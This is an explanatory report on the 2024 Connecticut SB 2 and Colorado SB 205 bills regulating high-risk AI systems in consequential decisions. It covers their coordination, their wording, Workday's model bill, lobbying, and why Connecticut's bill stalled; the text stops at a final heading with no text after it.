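# The Connecticut and Colorado High-Risk AI Bills of 2024: How James Maroney and Robert Rodriguez Coordinated Them, and Why Only One Passed

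## How did two state senators come to sponsor the same bill?

In 2024 two Democratic state senators, James Maroney of Connecticut and Robert Rodriguez of Colorado, sponsored nearly identical bills to curb discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Maroney's bill, SB 2, passed the Connecticut Senate but died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it. Governor Jared Polis signed Rodriguez's bill, SB 24-205 (SB 205), on May 17, 2024, but Colorado replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect.

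Both sponsors were well placed to advance a bill. Maroney co-chaired the Connecticut legislature's General Law Committee, and Rodriguez was majority leader of the Colorado Senate. Both had worked on data privacy before they turned to AI.

The two bills shared a few terms that much of the later argument depends on. A **consequential decision** materially affects a person's access to, or terms of, things such as employment, education, lending, housing, insurance or health care. A **high-risk AI system** makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making it, so a program can count as high-risk even when a person makes the final decision. **Algorithmic discrimination** is unlawful differential treatment of, or impact on, a protected group that results from the use of an AI system. A **developer** is a business that builds or substantially modifies an AI system, and a **deployer**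 is a business that uses one to make or inform decisions about people.

Suppose a software company sells a hospital a program that scores résumés, and the hospital uses the scores to choose which nurses to interview. The software company is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. Unlike the hospital's spam filter, the program is a high-risk AI system if its scores weigh heavily enough in the choice.

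### From privacy law to AI

At a late 2023 conference of the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, Maroney described how the collaboration began. He was working on the bill that became the Connecticut Data Privacy Act of 2022 when he began talking to Rodriguez, who was working on Colorado's privacy act. Legislators tend to work in what Maroney called a "state silo", not knowing what their counterparts elsewhere are doing. A colleague in another capitol could confirm or correct what Maroney was hearing about other states. The two could also discuss how privacy bills were being passed and whether businesses could comply with them.

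Another reason to coordinate was that technology companies had complained for years about a patchwork of state privacy laws. Maroney said in Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers* that legislators had heard the complaint "loud and clear". One way to avoid conflicting definitions across states is to agree on them before anyone files a bill.

Maroney's first AI bill came before any of that work. SB 1103, which became Public Act 23-16 in 2023, started out with ambitious AI rules, but by the time it passed, most of its obligations fell on state agencies. It required the Office of Policy and Management to write policies by February 1, 2024 on how public bodies use AI, including guidance on avoiding unlawful discrimination, and it required the Department of Administrative Services to formally assess the agencies' systems. The act also created a state AI Working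 Group, here called the Connecticut task force, to study AI further. Connecticut still had no comparable rules for private employers or lenders.

### The multistate group

In May 2023 Maroney told Pluribus News of a plan to bring legislators from different states together on AI. The plan led to the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group (the multistate group), which is separate from the Connecticut task force. More than 60 lawmakers from over half the states began meeting that September. By the time of the IAPP conference, the group was meeting every two weeks, and Maroney said it included almost 30 states and 100 lawmakers and staff. In October 2024 the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), the Washington think tank that convened the group, announced that the group had more than 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states.

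Any state legislator, state-level official or current staff member could take part, so the figure of 200 members shows interest rather than agreement. A steering committee of about a dozen people had the real influence over the agenda. Maroney chaired it, and its members included Rodriguez, Republicans from Alaska, Florida and Texas, Democrats from several other states, and an official of California's privacy agency.

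The group alternated between open and closed sessions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* page. In open sessions, outside experts gave presentations and joined roundtable discussions. Closed sessions were for lawmakers and their staff, who could talk candidly about problems and approaches. Both followed the Chatham House Rule, which bars participants from disclosing who said what. Many of the lawmakers had no background in technology, and under this rule they could admit what they didn't understand without being identified. But the rule also left no public record of who proposed which idea, which has made later arguments about authorship hard to settle.

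The experts included European Union officials, privacy lawyers and scholars. Maroney also mentioned a member who had worked at Microsoft and another who had practised law, who could both guide colleagues through the harder material. The members also looked at which existing state laws had worked and might serve as templates.

Corporations and foundations fund the Future of Privacy Forum (the Forum). The Forum says it provided an administrative platform, helped the steering committee find speakers with differing views, and left the agenda to the lawmakers.

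### Whose bill was it?

Reporters gave two accounts of how the Connecticut and Colorado bills came to match. *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, from the Colorado news site The Sum & Substance, reports that Rodriguez and Maroney worked closely to write "identical bills" that other states or the federal government could use as a framework. Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* reports that Rodriguez's bill "borrowed heavily" from Connecticut's 37-page bill, which Maroney introduced in February 2024 after months of consultation. Later that year, Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate Dems make AI bill a 2025 priority* also described the Colorado law as based on Maroney's bill.

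Both accounts can be true. One senator probably drafted the text first, and the two then worked on it closely together. But "identical" is too strong a word for the two bills, which had the part on high-risk AI systems in common. Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024) lists political deepfakes and AI-made revenge pornography among the targets of SB 2. Rodriguez told the Colorado Senate on May 3 that SB 205 had begun with a much broader scope and that its core was now "high-risk discrimination".

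Bloomberg Law reported that Maroney wrote SB 2 with the multistate group's help, and Miller (2024), in *US states building on EU framework for AI regulation*, called Colorado's law the group's most successful result so far. Both descriptions are fair in that the group gave the sponsors shared definitions, access to experts and a circle of interested colleagues. But it would be misleading to conclude that the group adopted a text and sent it out to the states. According to the Forum's page, the group did not aim to advance specific proposals, and a model bill written by some members would not imply endorsement by the rest.

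The timing also supports this, because the group's own model bill came later. In December 2024, more than 60 lawmakers from 32 states, including Maroney and Rodriguez, signed an open letter promising draft models by the beginning of January, which the IAPP published. Maroney announced a public forum for January 13, 2025, to take comments on the model and on a separate proposal from Texas Republican representative Giovanni Capriglione that might suit conservative states.

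By the end of that month, outside groups were giving the legislators their views. Bethany Abbate, speaking for a software trade association on "the model legislation and the CT variation", asked for narrower definitions of "algorithmic discrimination" and "substantial factor" (Abbate, 2025). In the same week, a speaker from the Electronic Privacy Information Center pressed for broad definitions and a right for individuals to sue (EPIC, 2025).

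All of this happened more than six months after Polis signed SB 205. The multistate group did not give Maroney and Rodriguez a finished bill in 2024. If there was any borrowing, the group most likely drew on the senators' bills for its model.

### The news conference of April 18, 2024

The alliance was public while both bills were still pending. Maroney organised an online news conference on April 18, 2024, where he and Rodriguez appeared with Capriglione, Republican Senator Shelley Hughes of Alaska, and two Democrats, Delegate Michelle Maldonado of Virginia and Representative Zack Hawkins of North Carolina. They told technology companies and trade groups that constituents wanted guardrails on AI and that an effort to block regulation altogether would be poorly received. Pluribus News' *Lawmakers call out tech industry lobbying on AI regulation* gives a full account of the conference.

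Maroney wanted good-faith suggestions, and he did not consider a recent proposal from the Consumer Technology Association, a national trade group, to delete nearly all of SB 2 to be one. Capriglione and Maldonado advised lobbyists to stop asking for exemptions for their own industries. Capriglione also complained that several companies had asked for state-level regulation a year earlier and were now fighting it. Hughes argued that industry would be worse off if legislators did nothing and things then went wrong.

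The event was meant for reporters, but Maroney said lobbyists got hold of the link and filled the Zoom room to capacity. Banks, carmakers, and telecommunications and technology companies had people listening. A seventh legislator, Republican Representative Todd Jones of Georgia, was due to speak but could not get in.

Not everyone in the audience was hostile. David Edmonson of TechNet, a technology trade group, said his organisation was meeting with sponsors to find legislation that addressed risks and left room for innovation. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, welcomed the event. His organisation was urging Maroney and others to strengthen their bills.

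The panel showed that interest in regulating AI crossed party lines, but not that six states were about to pass the same law. The Texas legislature would not meet again until 2025, Hughes's own bill dealt with election deepfakes and government use of AI, and Maldonado spoke of her Virginia bill as something from earlier in the year. The next few weeks mattered far more to Maroney and Rodriguez than to their colleagues.

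### Was the Forum importing European rules?

The multistate group attracted little criticism in 2024, but more once similar bills began to appear in other states. In January 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball (2025) pointed out in *The Coming Year of AI Regulation in the States* that the sponsors of the Connecticut, Colorado, Virginia and Texas bills all sat on the group's steering committee. He wrote that the bills "seem to have emerged" from the group.

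Ball went further a month later in *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, a post in Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Ball argued that the Forum's role was, in many ways, to export European technology regulation to American legislatures. Ball's best evidence was that Virginia's 2025 bill contained, in almost the same words, the four exemptions from the high-risk category in the EU's AI Act. These cover, for example, systems that perform "a narrow procedural task" or improve the result of work a person has already done. Ball conceded that it was impossible to say who had led the drafting, but found it hard to believe that the Forum had been entirely neutral.

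The wording does match, but it comes from a 2025 Virginia bill. The match shows that whoever drafted the clause drew on the European text, not that the Forum supplied it. A shared clause also doesn't make two laws alike. *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared the same Virginia bill with the AI Act and judged the similarities superficial and "hugely outweighed by differences".

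The legislators themselves gave better evidence of European influence on the group. In a livestreamed discussion in May 2024, reported by Miller, they said they had wanted the EU's input because a primary goal was to make rules compatible across jurisdictions. They also said EU officials had addressed the group several times. Rodriguez summed up the attitude as "well the EU is doing it, so we can do it". The legislators spoke openly about European ideas, so a think tank did not need to introduce those ideas covertly.

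Other critics objected to the Future of Privacy Forum's funding. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, wrote in a Fox News opinion piece that federal agencies under President Biden had committed nearly $5 million to the Forum, and accused it of drafting state bills that mirrored Biden's agenda. Jules Polonetsky, the Forum's chief executive, responded to the critics on February 25, 2025. He denied that the Forum worked to import European-style regulation and said that over 90% of its funding came from the private sector. The federal money paid for work on cross-border data flows and privacy-enhancing technologies, and none of it went to the multistate group. Capriglione had worked on the Texas bill with a well-known conservative think tank, and the Forum had played no part.

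Polonetsky's answer about the grants is specific, and nothing in Lonsdale's article contradicts it. The claim of neutrality is a little harder to accept fully. Tatiana Rice, the Forum's contact for experts who wanted to address the group, had publicly called SB 205 "a watershed moment" when Polis signed it. Praising a law is very different from writing it, but it is understandable that the law's opponents were not reassured.

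In the same statement, Polonetsky announced that the Forum would stop supporting the group, to protect its reputation for non-partisanship. But in April, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the US Senate Commerce Committee, opened an inquiry into the Forum's use of federal grants. The committee announced it in *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*.

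### Who has run the group since?

For some months, the group's own members seem to have run it. In April 2025, Maroney told Privacy Daily that the group was "on pause", that the Forum had given "purely" administrative support, and that a new entity would help convene legislators (*Conn. Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI, Privacy Bills*, 2025).

In May 2025, members of the multistate AI group were preparing an open letter against a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025). Senator Katie Fry Hester of Maryland was approaching the Republicans who had signed the December letter. The US Senate voted 99–1 on July 1 to drop the proposal. Members planned to meet the next day, and Representative Monique Priestley of Vermont said in Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers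 Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) that they would discuss the group's formal structure.

Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy held the first meeting of its State AI Policy Forum on September 26, 2025. *The State AI Policy Forum* (Kshirsagar, 2025) describes invitation-only sessions under the Chatham House Rule, with a steering committee of state legislators to guide the choice of topics. This closely resembles the old arrangement, with a university in place of the think tank. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* called the forum a new group that would give legislators "a fresh start". Kshirsagar's announcement does not mention the multistate group, and it is unclear whether the forum formally replaced that group or just took over its work.

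## What did the two bills require, and where did their wording come from?

The 2024 bills, Connecticut's SB 2 (*An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence*) and Colorado's SB 205 (*Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems*), had much the same rules on high-risk AI systems. Both changed a good deal between introduction and final vote, so any comparison depends on which versions are used.

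### The shared rules, step by step

Almost all of the duties in the two bills applied only to high-risk AI systems. The most disputed point was how much a system had to influence a consequential decision to count as high-risk, and Connecticut's standard changed in April 2024.

Both bills required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Much as in negligence law, a company had to be as careful as a sensible company would be, but it did not have to guarantee a fair result. Each bill also contained a rebuttable presumption. If a company had carried out the specific duties in the bill, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. A company that followed every step could therefore have a good defence even if its system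 turned out to be biased.

Developers' specific duties were mostly to pass on information. Under SB 2 as introduced, a developer had to give each deployer a statement of the system's intended uses and document its known limitations, the type of training data, the testing and the steps taken against discrimination. Deployers were also entitled to any other information they reasonably needed for their own impact assessments. The developer had to publish, on its website or in a public inventory, a summary of the types of high-risk systems it offered and how it managed their risks. If it learned that a system had caused discrimination, or probably had, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and all known deployers. Connecticut's text let developers withhold trade secrets and any "other confidential or proprietary information". This exception was generous because the industry treats most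 of its training data as proprietary.

Deployers had more to do. Before using a high-risk system, a deployer needed a risk-management policy that was reasonable given the company's size and a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It also had to complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, outputs, discrimination risks and safeguards. SB 2 as introduced required a new assessment within 90 days of any substantial modification, and a yearly review to check that the system was not discriminating. SB 205 as signed went slightly further, requiring the assessment itself every year. However, Connecticut's original text called for the policy to "eliminate" foreseeable risks, while Colorado's law requires deployers only to mitigate them.

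SB 2 gave consumers more rights as it was amended. The February text entitled them only to a notice that a high-risk system was in use, a plain-language description of how it worked, and someone to contact. According to *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024), from the Connecticut Business & Industry Association (CBIA), a business lobby, an April 17 amendment added a right to appeal an adverse decision, with human review if technically feasible. The version that passed a week later also entitled anyone who received such a decision to the main reasons for it and a chance to correct wrong personal data. SB 205 as signed contains the same rights to reasons, correction and appeal.

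Only the attorney general could enforce either bill, and neither gave consumers a right to sue. A violation counted as an unfair trade practice under both bills, as Lords explains for Colorado in *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The attorney general could demand a company's impact assessments, but Connecticut's bill exempted them from freedom-of-information requests.

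### Where the bills differed

The table compares SB 2 as the Connecticut Senate passed it with SB 205 as Polis signed it, and notes some earlier provisions.

| | SB 2 (Connecticut) | SB 205 (Colorado) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services, plus criminal justice | The same list without criminal justice |
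| Small-business exemption | Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees that do not train the system on their own data | A similar test, but notice and appeal duties still apply |
| General-purpose and generative AI | Broad duties as introduced; as passed, labels on AI-generated content and a task force to study the rest | Documentation duties for general-purpose models as introduced; none as signed |
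| Start date | July 1, 2025 as introduced; February 1, 2026 as passed | July 1, 2025 as introduced; February 1, 2026 as signed |
| Cure period | 60 days to fix a violation, until June 30, 2026 | None, but a defence for companies that find and fix their own violations |
| Deepfakes | Criminal penalties for intimate images and deceptive election media | None |
| Workforce | AI training programmes and an online-era "Citizens AI Academy" | None |

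The two bills' start dates moved together. DataGuidance's *Colorado* (2024) gives July 1, 2025 for the bill Rodriguez introduced, the same date as in Maroney's. Connecticut's April 17 amendment moved its date for high-risk systems to October 1, 2025. By its Senate vote, the date was February 1, 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Setting the Stage*, and Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the same date for Colorado's law. The dates are unlikely to have matched twice by chance.

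The delay shortened Connecticut's cure period, during which the attorney general had to let companies fix any curable violation before taking them to court. The February text gave them a full year, but the later start left only five months because the period still ended on June 30, 2026.

The cuts to the generative AI provisions were much larger. SB 2 as introduced would have required developers of generative systems to use reasonable care against a long list of harms, including emotional and reputational injury, intrusions on privacy and infringement of intellectual property. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, would also have had duties on data quality, cybersecurity and labelling, with an exemption for many open-source models. Little of this survived in the version that passed. Both bills kept a rule that a business must tell people when they are dealing with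 an AI system, unless it is obvious.

The small-business exemption did not satisfy CBIA. In *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation* (2024), CBIA gave the example of a small employer that buys hiring software "off-the-shelf" and uses it without modification. It argued that the employer would presumably lose the exemption, because the software would need fine-tuning on the employer's own data. This contradicts the example, since fine-tuning is a modification. CBIA's stronger objection was that the bill did not define "training", which left an employer unsure whether ordinary customisation would count.

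The definitions of algorithmic discrimination also differed, at least for most of the session. SB 205 as signed covers use of an AI system that "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact". The Connecticut General Assembly's late April print of SB 2 still covered a system that "materially increases the risk of any unjustified" treatment or impact. Connecticut's wording was broader because it did not require that anyone had yet suffered the treatment, and because "unjustified" could reach conduct that existing discrimination law allowed. The practical difference was probably smaller, since the duty of care in both bills concerned foreseeable risks.

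The parts found only in SB 2 had little to do with discrimination. Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Advancement of Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2024) lists an update to the law on intimate images and a ban on deceptive AI-generated election media, with stronger penalties for those trying to reach 10,000 or more people. BillTrack50's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds certificate programmes, a state computing cluster and pilot projects for generative AI in state agencies.

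### Workday's model bill

Some of SB 2's wording closely matched a confidential model bill drafted by Workday. The company sells human-resources software to more than half of the Fortune 500, including AI tools that help employers screen applicants. In March 2024, The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* described the draft, which The Record's publisher, Recorded Future News, had obtained. The draft had apparently circulated widely among state lawmakers and their aides.

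The Record found language closely resembling central parts of the draft in bills introduced in six states: New York and Washington (January 8), Connecticut and Rhode Island (February 7), Illinois (February 8) and California (February 15). Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Rhode Island or Illinois. The list did not include Colorado, where Rodriguez introduced SB 205 on April 10, after the article appeared.

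In October 2023, Chandler Morse, Workday's vice president for corporate affairs, told Maryland legislators that the company was in "active" discussions in at least five state capitals, and urged states to adopt a common model. Microsoft and other technology companies were also offering legislators guidance. Representative Clyde Shavers of Washington said he had worked with Workday and several other companies on his bill.

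Maroney told The Record that Workday executives had sent him their model bill and that he had considered its ideas. He also said SB 2 was still being refined. On March 1, a Workday executive presented the company's approach to the multistate group.

That presentation cannot explain the language in SB 2 as introduced, because Maroney had filed the bill more than three weeks earlier. The Workday draft sent directly to him is a more plausible source. But Workday may not have invented the most disputed phrase, "controlling factor". The Forum's *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024) traces its first legislative use to AB 331, a 2023 California bill. Workday could have supplied the phrase to California or picked it up there. The matching text shows that Maroney drew on Workday's draft or on an earlier text that both used, and his own account makes the draft more likely. The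 match does not show that Workday wrote the rest of SB 2, much of which deals with subjects, such as deepfakes, that a human-resources company has little reason to care about.

### From "controlling factor" to "substantial factor"

According to The Record, Workday's template applied to a tool "specifically developed and marketed" or modified to be "the controlling factor" in a consequential decision. SB 2 as introduced used similar words to define an "automated decision tool". Its main definition, for a high-risk system, was a little broader and covered systems that, when deployed, made a consequential decision or were "a controlling factor" in making it. The bill did not define "a controlling factor".

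Critics thought it would let almost every employer avoid the law, because few companies would admit that software controlled their hiring and no independent auditor would check. "It creates a loophole that swallows the entire law," Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told The Record. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also objected that an employer that considered itself outside the law would not have to tell applicants about the tool, so they would have no reason to challenge it.

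Workday replied that the law should separate decisions that AI controls from those in which "an informed human is in the loop" and remains accountable. This is reasonable, since a recruiter who studies every application and glances at a score is doing something different from a program that sends out rejections by itself. But nothing in the wording required the human to be informed, so a manager who approved a list of rejections without reading it could also be described as making the final decision.

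There is some evidence that employers do take advantage of such tests. New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Rice and colleagues cite a study by Lucas Wright and others of 391 employers subject to the law, which found only 18 audit reports and 13 transparency notices. Some of the employers that published neither may not have used such tools, but outsiders could not tell which. The result also suggests that an audit requirement may not solve the problem, since an employer that decides the law does not apply to it will not commission an audit.

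Industry groups also objected to broader tests, arguing that a law covering anything that "facilitates" a decision could apply to calculators, spreadsheets and scheduling tools. Rice and colleagues place "substantial factor" between that test and "controlling factor". They report that the compromise was supported neither by industry groups, which found it unclear, nor by civil-rights groups, which found it too weak.

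SB 2's wording at first became closer to Workday's, then moved away from it. On March 12, the Connecticut General Assembly's General Law Committee approved a substitute text that limited high-risk systems to those "specifically developed and marketed", or intentionally and substantially modified, to make a consequential decision or be a controlling factor in one. This definition would not have covered a general-purpose chatbot that an employer used to reject applicants, unless someone had modified it for that purpose. The committee approved the text eleven days after Workday's presentation to the multistate group, so the presentation may have influenced the wording, but the committee could also have derived it from the definition already in the February text.

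CBIA's summary of the April 17 amendment still has "controlling factor". Its summary of the bill that the Senate passed on April 24 has "substantial factor" instead, and no longer includes the requirement about development and marketing. The change most likely came from a second amendment, which the Senate adopted on the day of the vote. Scherer's organisation had been pressing Maroney to strengthen the bill that month, though this does not prove that its lobbying was decisive. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a December guide from the legislature's research office, still used "controlling factor" to define a high-risk system.

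Rice and colleagues report that SB 2 introduced the phrase "substantial factor" and that Colorado's law adopted it later. If they have the order right, the phrase reached Colorado within two weeks, since the legislature passed SB 205 on May 8. SB 205 as signed defines a substantial factor as something that is generated by an AI system, assists in making a consequential decision, and can alter the outcome.

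### An example: 500 applicants

Suppose an employer with 300 staff buys a tool that ranks 500 applicants for a job. A recruiter reads the top 50 applications and chooses whom to interview, and no human looks at the other 450.

Under SB 2 as introduced, the result depends on what "controlling" means. The ranking alone seems to have decided the outcome for the 450. But the employer could argue that the recruiter chose where to stop reading, was free to read further and personally selected everyone who got an interview. If that argument succeeds, the tool is not a high-risk system. The vendor then doesn't have to give the employer documentation, the employer doesn't have to complete an impact assessment, and no one has to tell the applicants about the ranking. Under the March version, the vendor could also have argued that it marketed the tool to help recruiters, not to make decisions.

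If the argument fails, the vendor must supply its documentation and publish its summary. The employer must have a risk-management policy, complete an impact assessment and a yearly review, and notify all 500 applicants. Even then, the February text doesn't entitle rejected applicants to reasons, a chance to correct their data or an appeal.

Colorado's definition of "substantial factor" leaves much less room for dispute. The ranking comes from an AI system, assists the recruiter, and can plainly alter the outcome, because the applicant ranked 51st might have got an interview if ranked 50th. This is true however carefully the recruiter reads the top 50. The vendor and the employer have all the duties described in the previous paragraph, and each rejected applicant is also entitled to learn the reasons, correct wrong data and appeal.

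The example also shows why employers were alarmed. If even 200 of the 450 appealed and human review was feasible, someone would have to read 200 applications that the employer had bought the tool to avoid reading. For an applicant whose qualification was recorded wrongly, the purpose of the appeal is to have a person read the application.

### No audits and no right to sue

Both bills relied on impact assessments to check the systems they covered, and a deployer could carry these out itself or hire someone else to do them. Scherer contrasted this with an audit by a third party that is at least theoretically impartial, and said self-assessment brought "all of the potential conflicts of interest" one would expect. Workday called impact assessments a "tried and tested tool" and pointed out that California's bill, which the company supported, put state officials in charge of compliance. Critics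 replied that attorneys general lacked the staff, and often the expertise, to police AI in every workplace.

Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union objected to the lack of a right to sue, since most people expect to be able to sue over discrimination at work. The General Law Committee's March version of SB 2 offered an alternative, letting individuals take complaints against deployers to the state's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities. CBIA called this "a back-door private right of action" and welcomed its removal on April 17. Workday's model had no right to sue either, but Maroney could have taken that idea from his own 2022 privacy act, which also left enforcement to the attorney general alone.

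Neither bill took away existing rights under discrimination law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, was already suing Workday under such laws in federal court in California. He alleged that its screening software had led to his rejection from more than 100 jobs, and Workday said the case had no merit. An applicant in Connecticut or Colorado could have brought a similar case with or without the new bills, but would first have needed to know that an employer had used such software.

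## Why did SB 2 stall in Connecticut?

SB 2 died because House Speaker Matt Ritter, a Democrat like Lamont and Maroney, never called it for a vote. The dispute over the bill's rules for private companies had begun before Maroney filed it.

### A task force that agreed on half the bill

The Connecticut task force included legislators, scientists, academics and industry representatives. It finished its work in January 2024 with a 255-page report, according to the news site CT Mirror. CBIA's *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024) reports that the members reached consensus on election deepfakes, deepfake pornography and workforce training, but not on rules for companies that develop or use AI. CBIA was hardly neutral, but Maroney's own description doesn't contradict its account. He said the bill reflected the members' input, which doesn't mean they agreed.

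Maroney put the agreed and the disputed provisions into one bill. Most of the opposition concerned sections 1 to 7, which imposed duties on developers and deployers.

The General Law Committee held its public hearing on February 29. CBIA's *Public, Industry Debate Sweeping AI Bill* (2024) quotes Christopher Gilrein of TechNet, a task force participant, who called sections 1 to 7 "far more extensive" than the task force's recommendations. He wanted the committee to postpone those sections until the next session because federal agencies were working on the same problems under an executive order from President Biden. Andrew Kingman of the State Privacy & Security Coalition, an industry group, also asked for a bill closer to the recommendations.

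On March 12 the committee approved a revised bill 22–0. But Representative David Rutigliano, a senior Republican on the committee, told Government Technology in April that legislators were still redrafting it in private. He expected the deepfake provisions to pass, but said of the rest, "You can't squash innovation and scare these companies from Connecticut."

### The Senate vote and the veto threat

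In mid-April, Ritter warned Maroney that he was unlikely to call the bill for a vote unless it addressed the Lamont administration's concerns about sections 1 to 7. Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* gives the fullest account of what followed. Maroney narrowed the bill, notably by cutting most of the duties on general-purpose models, but not enough to satisfy the governor. The late switch to "substantial factor" made the Senate's final text broader in one important respect than the version Lamont's office had already found too broad.

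A proposed compromise failed on April 22, the day the Judiciary Committee approved the bill 29–6. Two days later the Senate passed it 24–12, with every Democrat in favour and every Republican against. The vote was a surprise and an unusually public break between Senate Democrats and a Democratic governor.

Republicans mostly called the bill premature. Senator John Kissel objected to a "nanny state" that would ask every business with 50 or more employees about its software. Senator Saud Anwar, a Democrat and a physician, replied that insurers were already using algorithms to deny medical claims within a second of filing.

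Ritter could have spared Lamont from having to threaten a veto openly by not calling the bill. But after the Senate vote, he indicated that he might call it unless the administration stated its position publicly. "They're gonna have to say, 'We would veto the bill,'" he said. Until then, Lamont's office had said only that he was concerned about a fast-moving field and did not want to "stymie innovation".

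Lamont then told reporters that he would veto it. On Tuesday, May 7, Maroney said the bill would not advance, and the session ended the next night. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bill Targeting Private Sector Stalls in Connecticut House* (2024) attributed the bill's failure to a standoff between Ritter and Lamont.

The parts of SB 2 that almost everyone supported failed too. Connecticut did not criminalize sharing deepfake pornography until 2025, when legislators put the provision in the budget bill.

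### Who lobbied, and for what

The Consumer Technology Association was the most visible opponent. It represents more than 1,000 technology companies, most of them small or mid-sized. It wrote to the General Law Committee's two chairmen, warning that the bill's compliance duties would reach "far beyond Connecticut". The week before the April 18 news conference, one of its lobbyists emailed Maroney to suggest a "significant scale down". The attached draft kept only the section on election deepfakes, according to Pluribus News, which saw the email. The association was also running advertisements against the bill in the state.

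That rewrite deleted the disputed rules, along with the training programmes and the ban on deepfake pornography, both of which the task force had supported. In a statement on April 22, the Consumer Technology Association (2024) said that states with similarly broad AI rules would get lower scores in its 2025 innovation rankings.

Other business groups were less hostile:

- CCIA (2024), a trade association of communications and technology firms, welcomed the bill's risk-based approach and its update to the law on intimate images. It wanted a narrower definition of AI, and protection for makers of general-purpose systems when users did harm.
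- CBIA supported the training programmes and a planned computing cluster, but opposed sections 1 to 7. In Hartford Business Journal's *CT's AI bill could be model for US*, its lobbyist Wyatt Bosworth warned of "burdensome reporting and constant fear of litigation and penalties". He added that insurers, banks and hospitals already worked under strict rules.
- The state's hospitals had concerns about the bill as drafted, according to Connecticut Hospital Association's *SB 2, An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024).
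- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to Ritter shortly after the Senate vote, urging the House not to take up SB 2 that term. It argued that existing laws already covered many uses of AI and that small businesses feared the cost of complying with different rules in each state.

Microsoft and IBM favoured the bill, and Maroney said on the day of the Senate vote that Google had moved from opposed to neutral. Large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, which may explain part of the split between them. But some smaller firms also favoured the bill. Matthew Wallace, who runs VRSIM, said in Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senate Democrats, Business Leaders, Students Advocate For Senate Bill 2's Advances* (2024) that clear requirements would "foster growth, not impede it".

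Consumer advocates wanted a stronger bill. Consumer Reports, the product-testing and advocacy organisation, asked for a definition of automated decision tools that businesses could not sidestep, and for specific explanations of consequential decisions. Newsday (2024) reported that advocates were still trying, at the time of the Senate vote, to restore a requirement that companies disclose more before using AI to make decisions about people.

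The hearing testimony records organisations' positions on SB 2, but the public figures do not show how much they spent lobbying on it. Government Technology, citing the Office of State Ethics, reported that the Consumer Technology Association had spent about $269,000 on lobbying at the state Capitol since 2021, a period that includes roughly three years before the bill existed. The article describes the money as spent on "the issue", but the total probably includes other subjects, since Maroney's first AI bill dates only from 2023.

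### Was Connecticut really acting alone?

Lamont worried most that AI startups would choose other states, fearing that "they'll be in Georgia or Texas" (Lazzaro, 2024, *Connecticut swings big on AI regulation—and strikes out*). He also did not want Connecticut to be first, and proposed that the governors act "as a collective" if the federal government would not lead. He thought the bill was moving too fast after two weeks of intense rewriting, and preferred a smaller bill on election deepfakes and deepfake pornography.

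His Department of Economic and Community Development had made a similar case at a public hearing, warning that some of the rules could hinder early-stage businesses. Its commissioner, Daniel O'Keefe, opposed Maroney's bills in both 2024 and 2025.

The sponsors disputed that waiting was the cautious choice. "Saying you want Congress to make regulations is saying you want no regulation," Maroney told Government Technology. Senate Majority Leader Bob Duff argued that the hands-off approach to the internet in the 1990s had led to many of the privacy and social media problems legislators now faced. Senate President Martin Looney conceded that the bill would need refining but thought legislators could do that later.

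Events in Colorado weaken the claim that Connecticut would have been alone. Pluribus News' *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov's veto threat* reported that on the night SB 2 died, the Colorado House gave preliminary approval to Rodriguez's bill, which had already passed the Senate. If both governors had signed, companies would have faced nearly the same rules on high-risk AI systems in both states, starting on the same day. Maroney had spent a year working with legislators in other states to avoid the patchwork of laws that Lamont feared.

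Still, Lamont had a point, because Colorado had not finished voting when he made his threat, and CBIA noted that Governor Polis's position was unclear. Even if Colorado passed its bill, only two states would be acting together. More importantly, a matching law in Colorado would not stop a startup in Hartford from moving to Boston. Rutigliano said some advocates wanted "triggers" that would delay full adoption until the surrounding states had passed similar laws. These would have addressed the risk of companies moving to a neighboring state.

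The administration's later statements suggest that competition mattered more to it than being first in the country. Colorado had a law by 2025, so Connecticut could no longer be the first state. But O'Keefe then told legislators that it was "irrational to be the first state in the region", according to MultiState's *Dueling Approaches Shape Connecticut's AI Policy* (2025). Lamont also began to speak of being first in the region.

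### The 2025 SB 2

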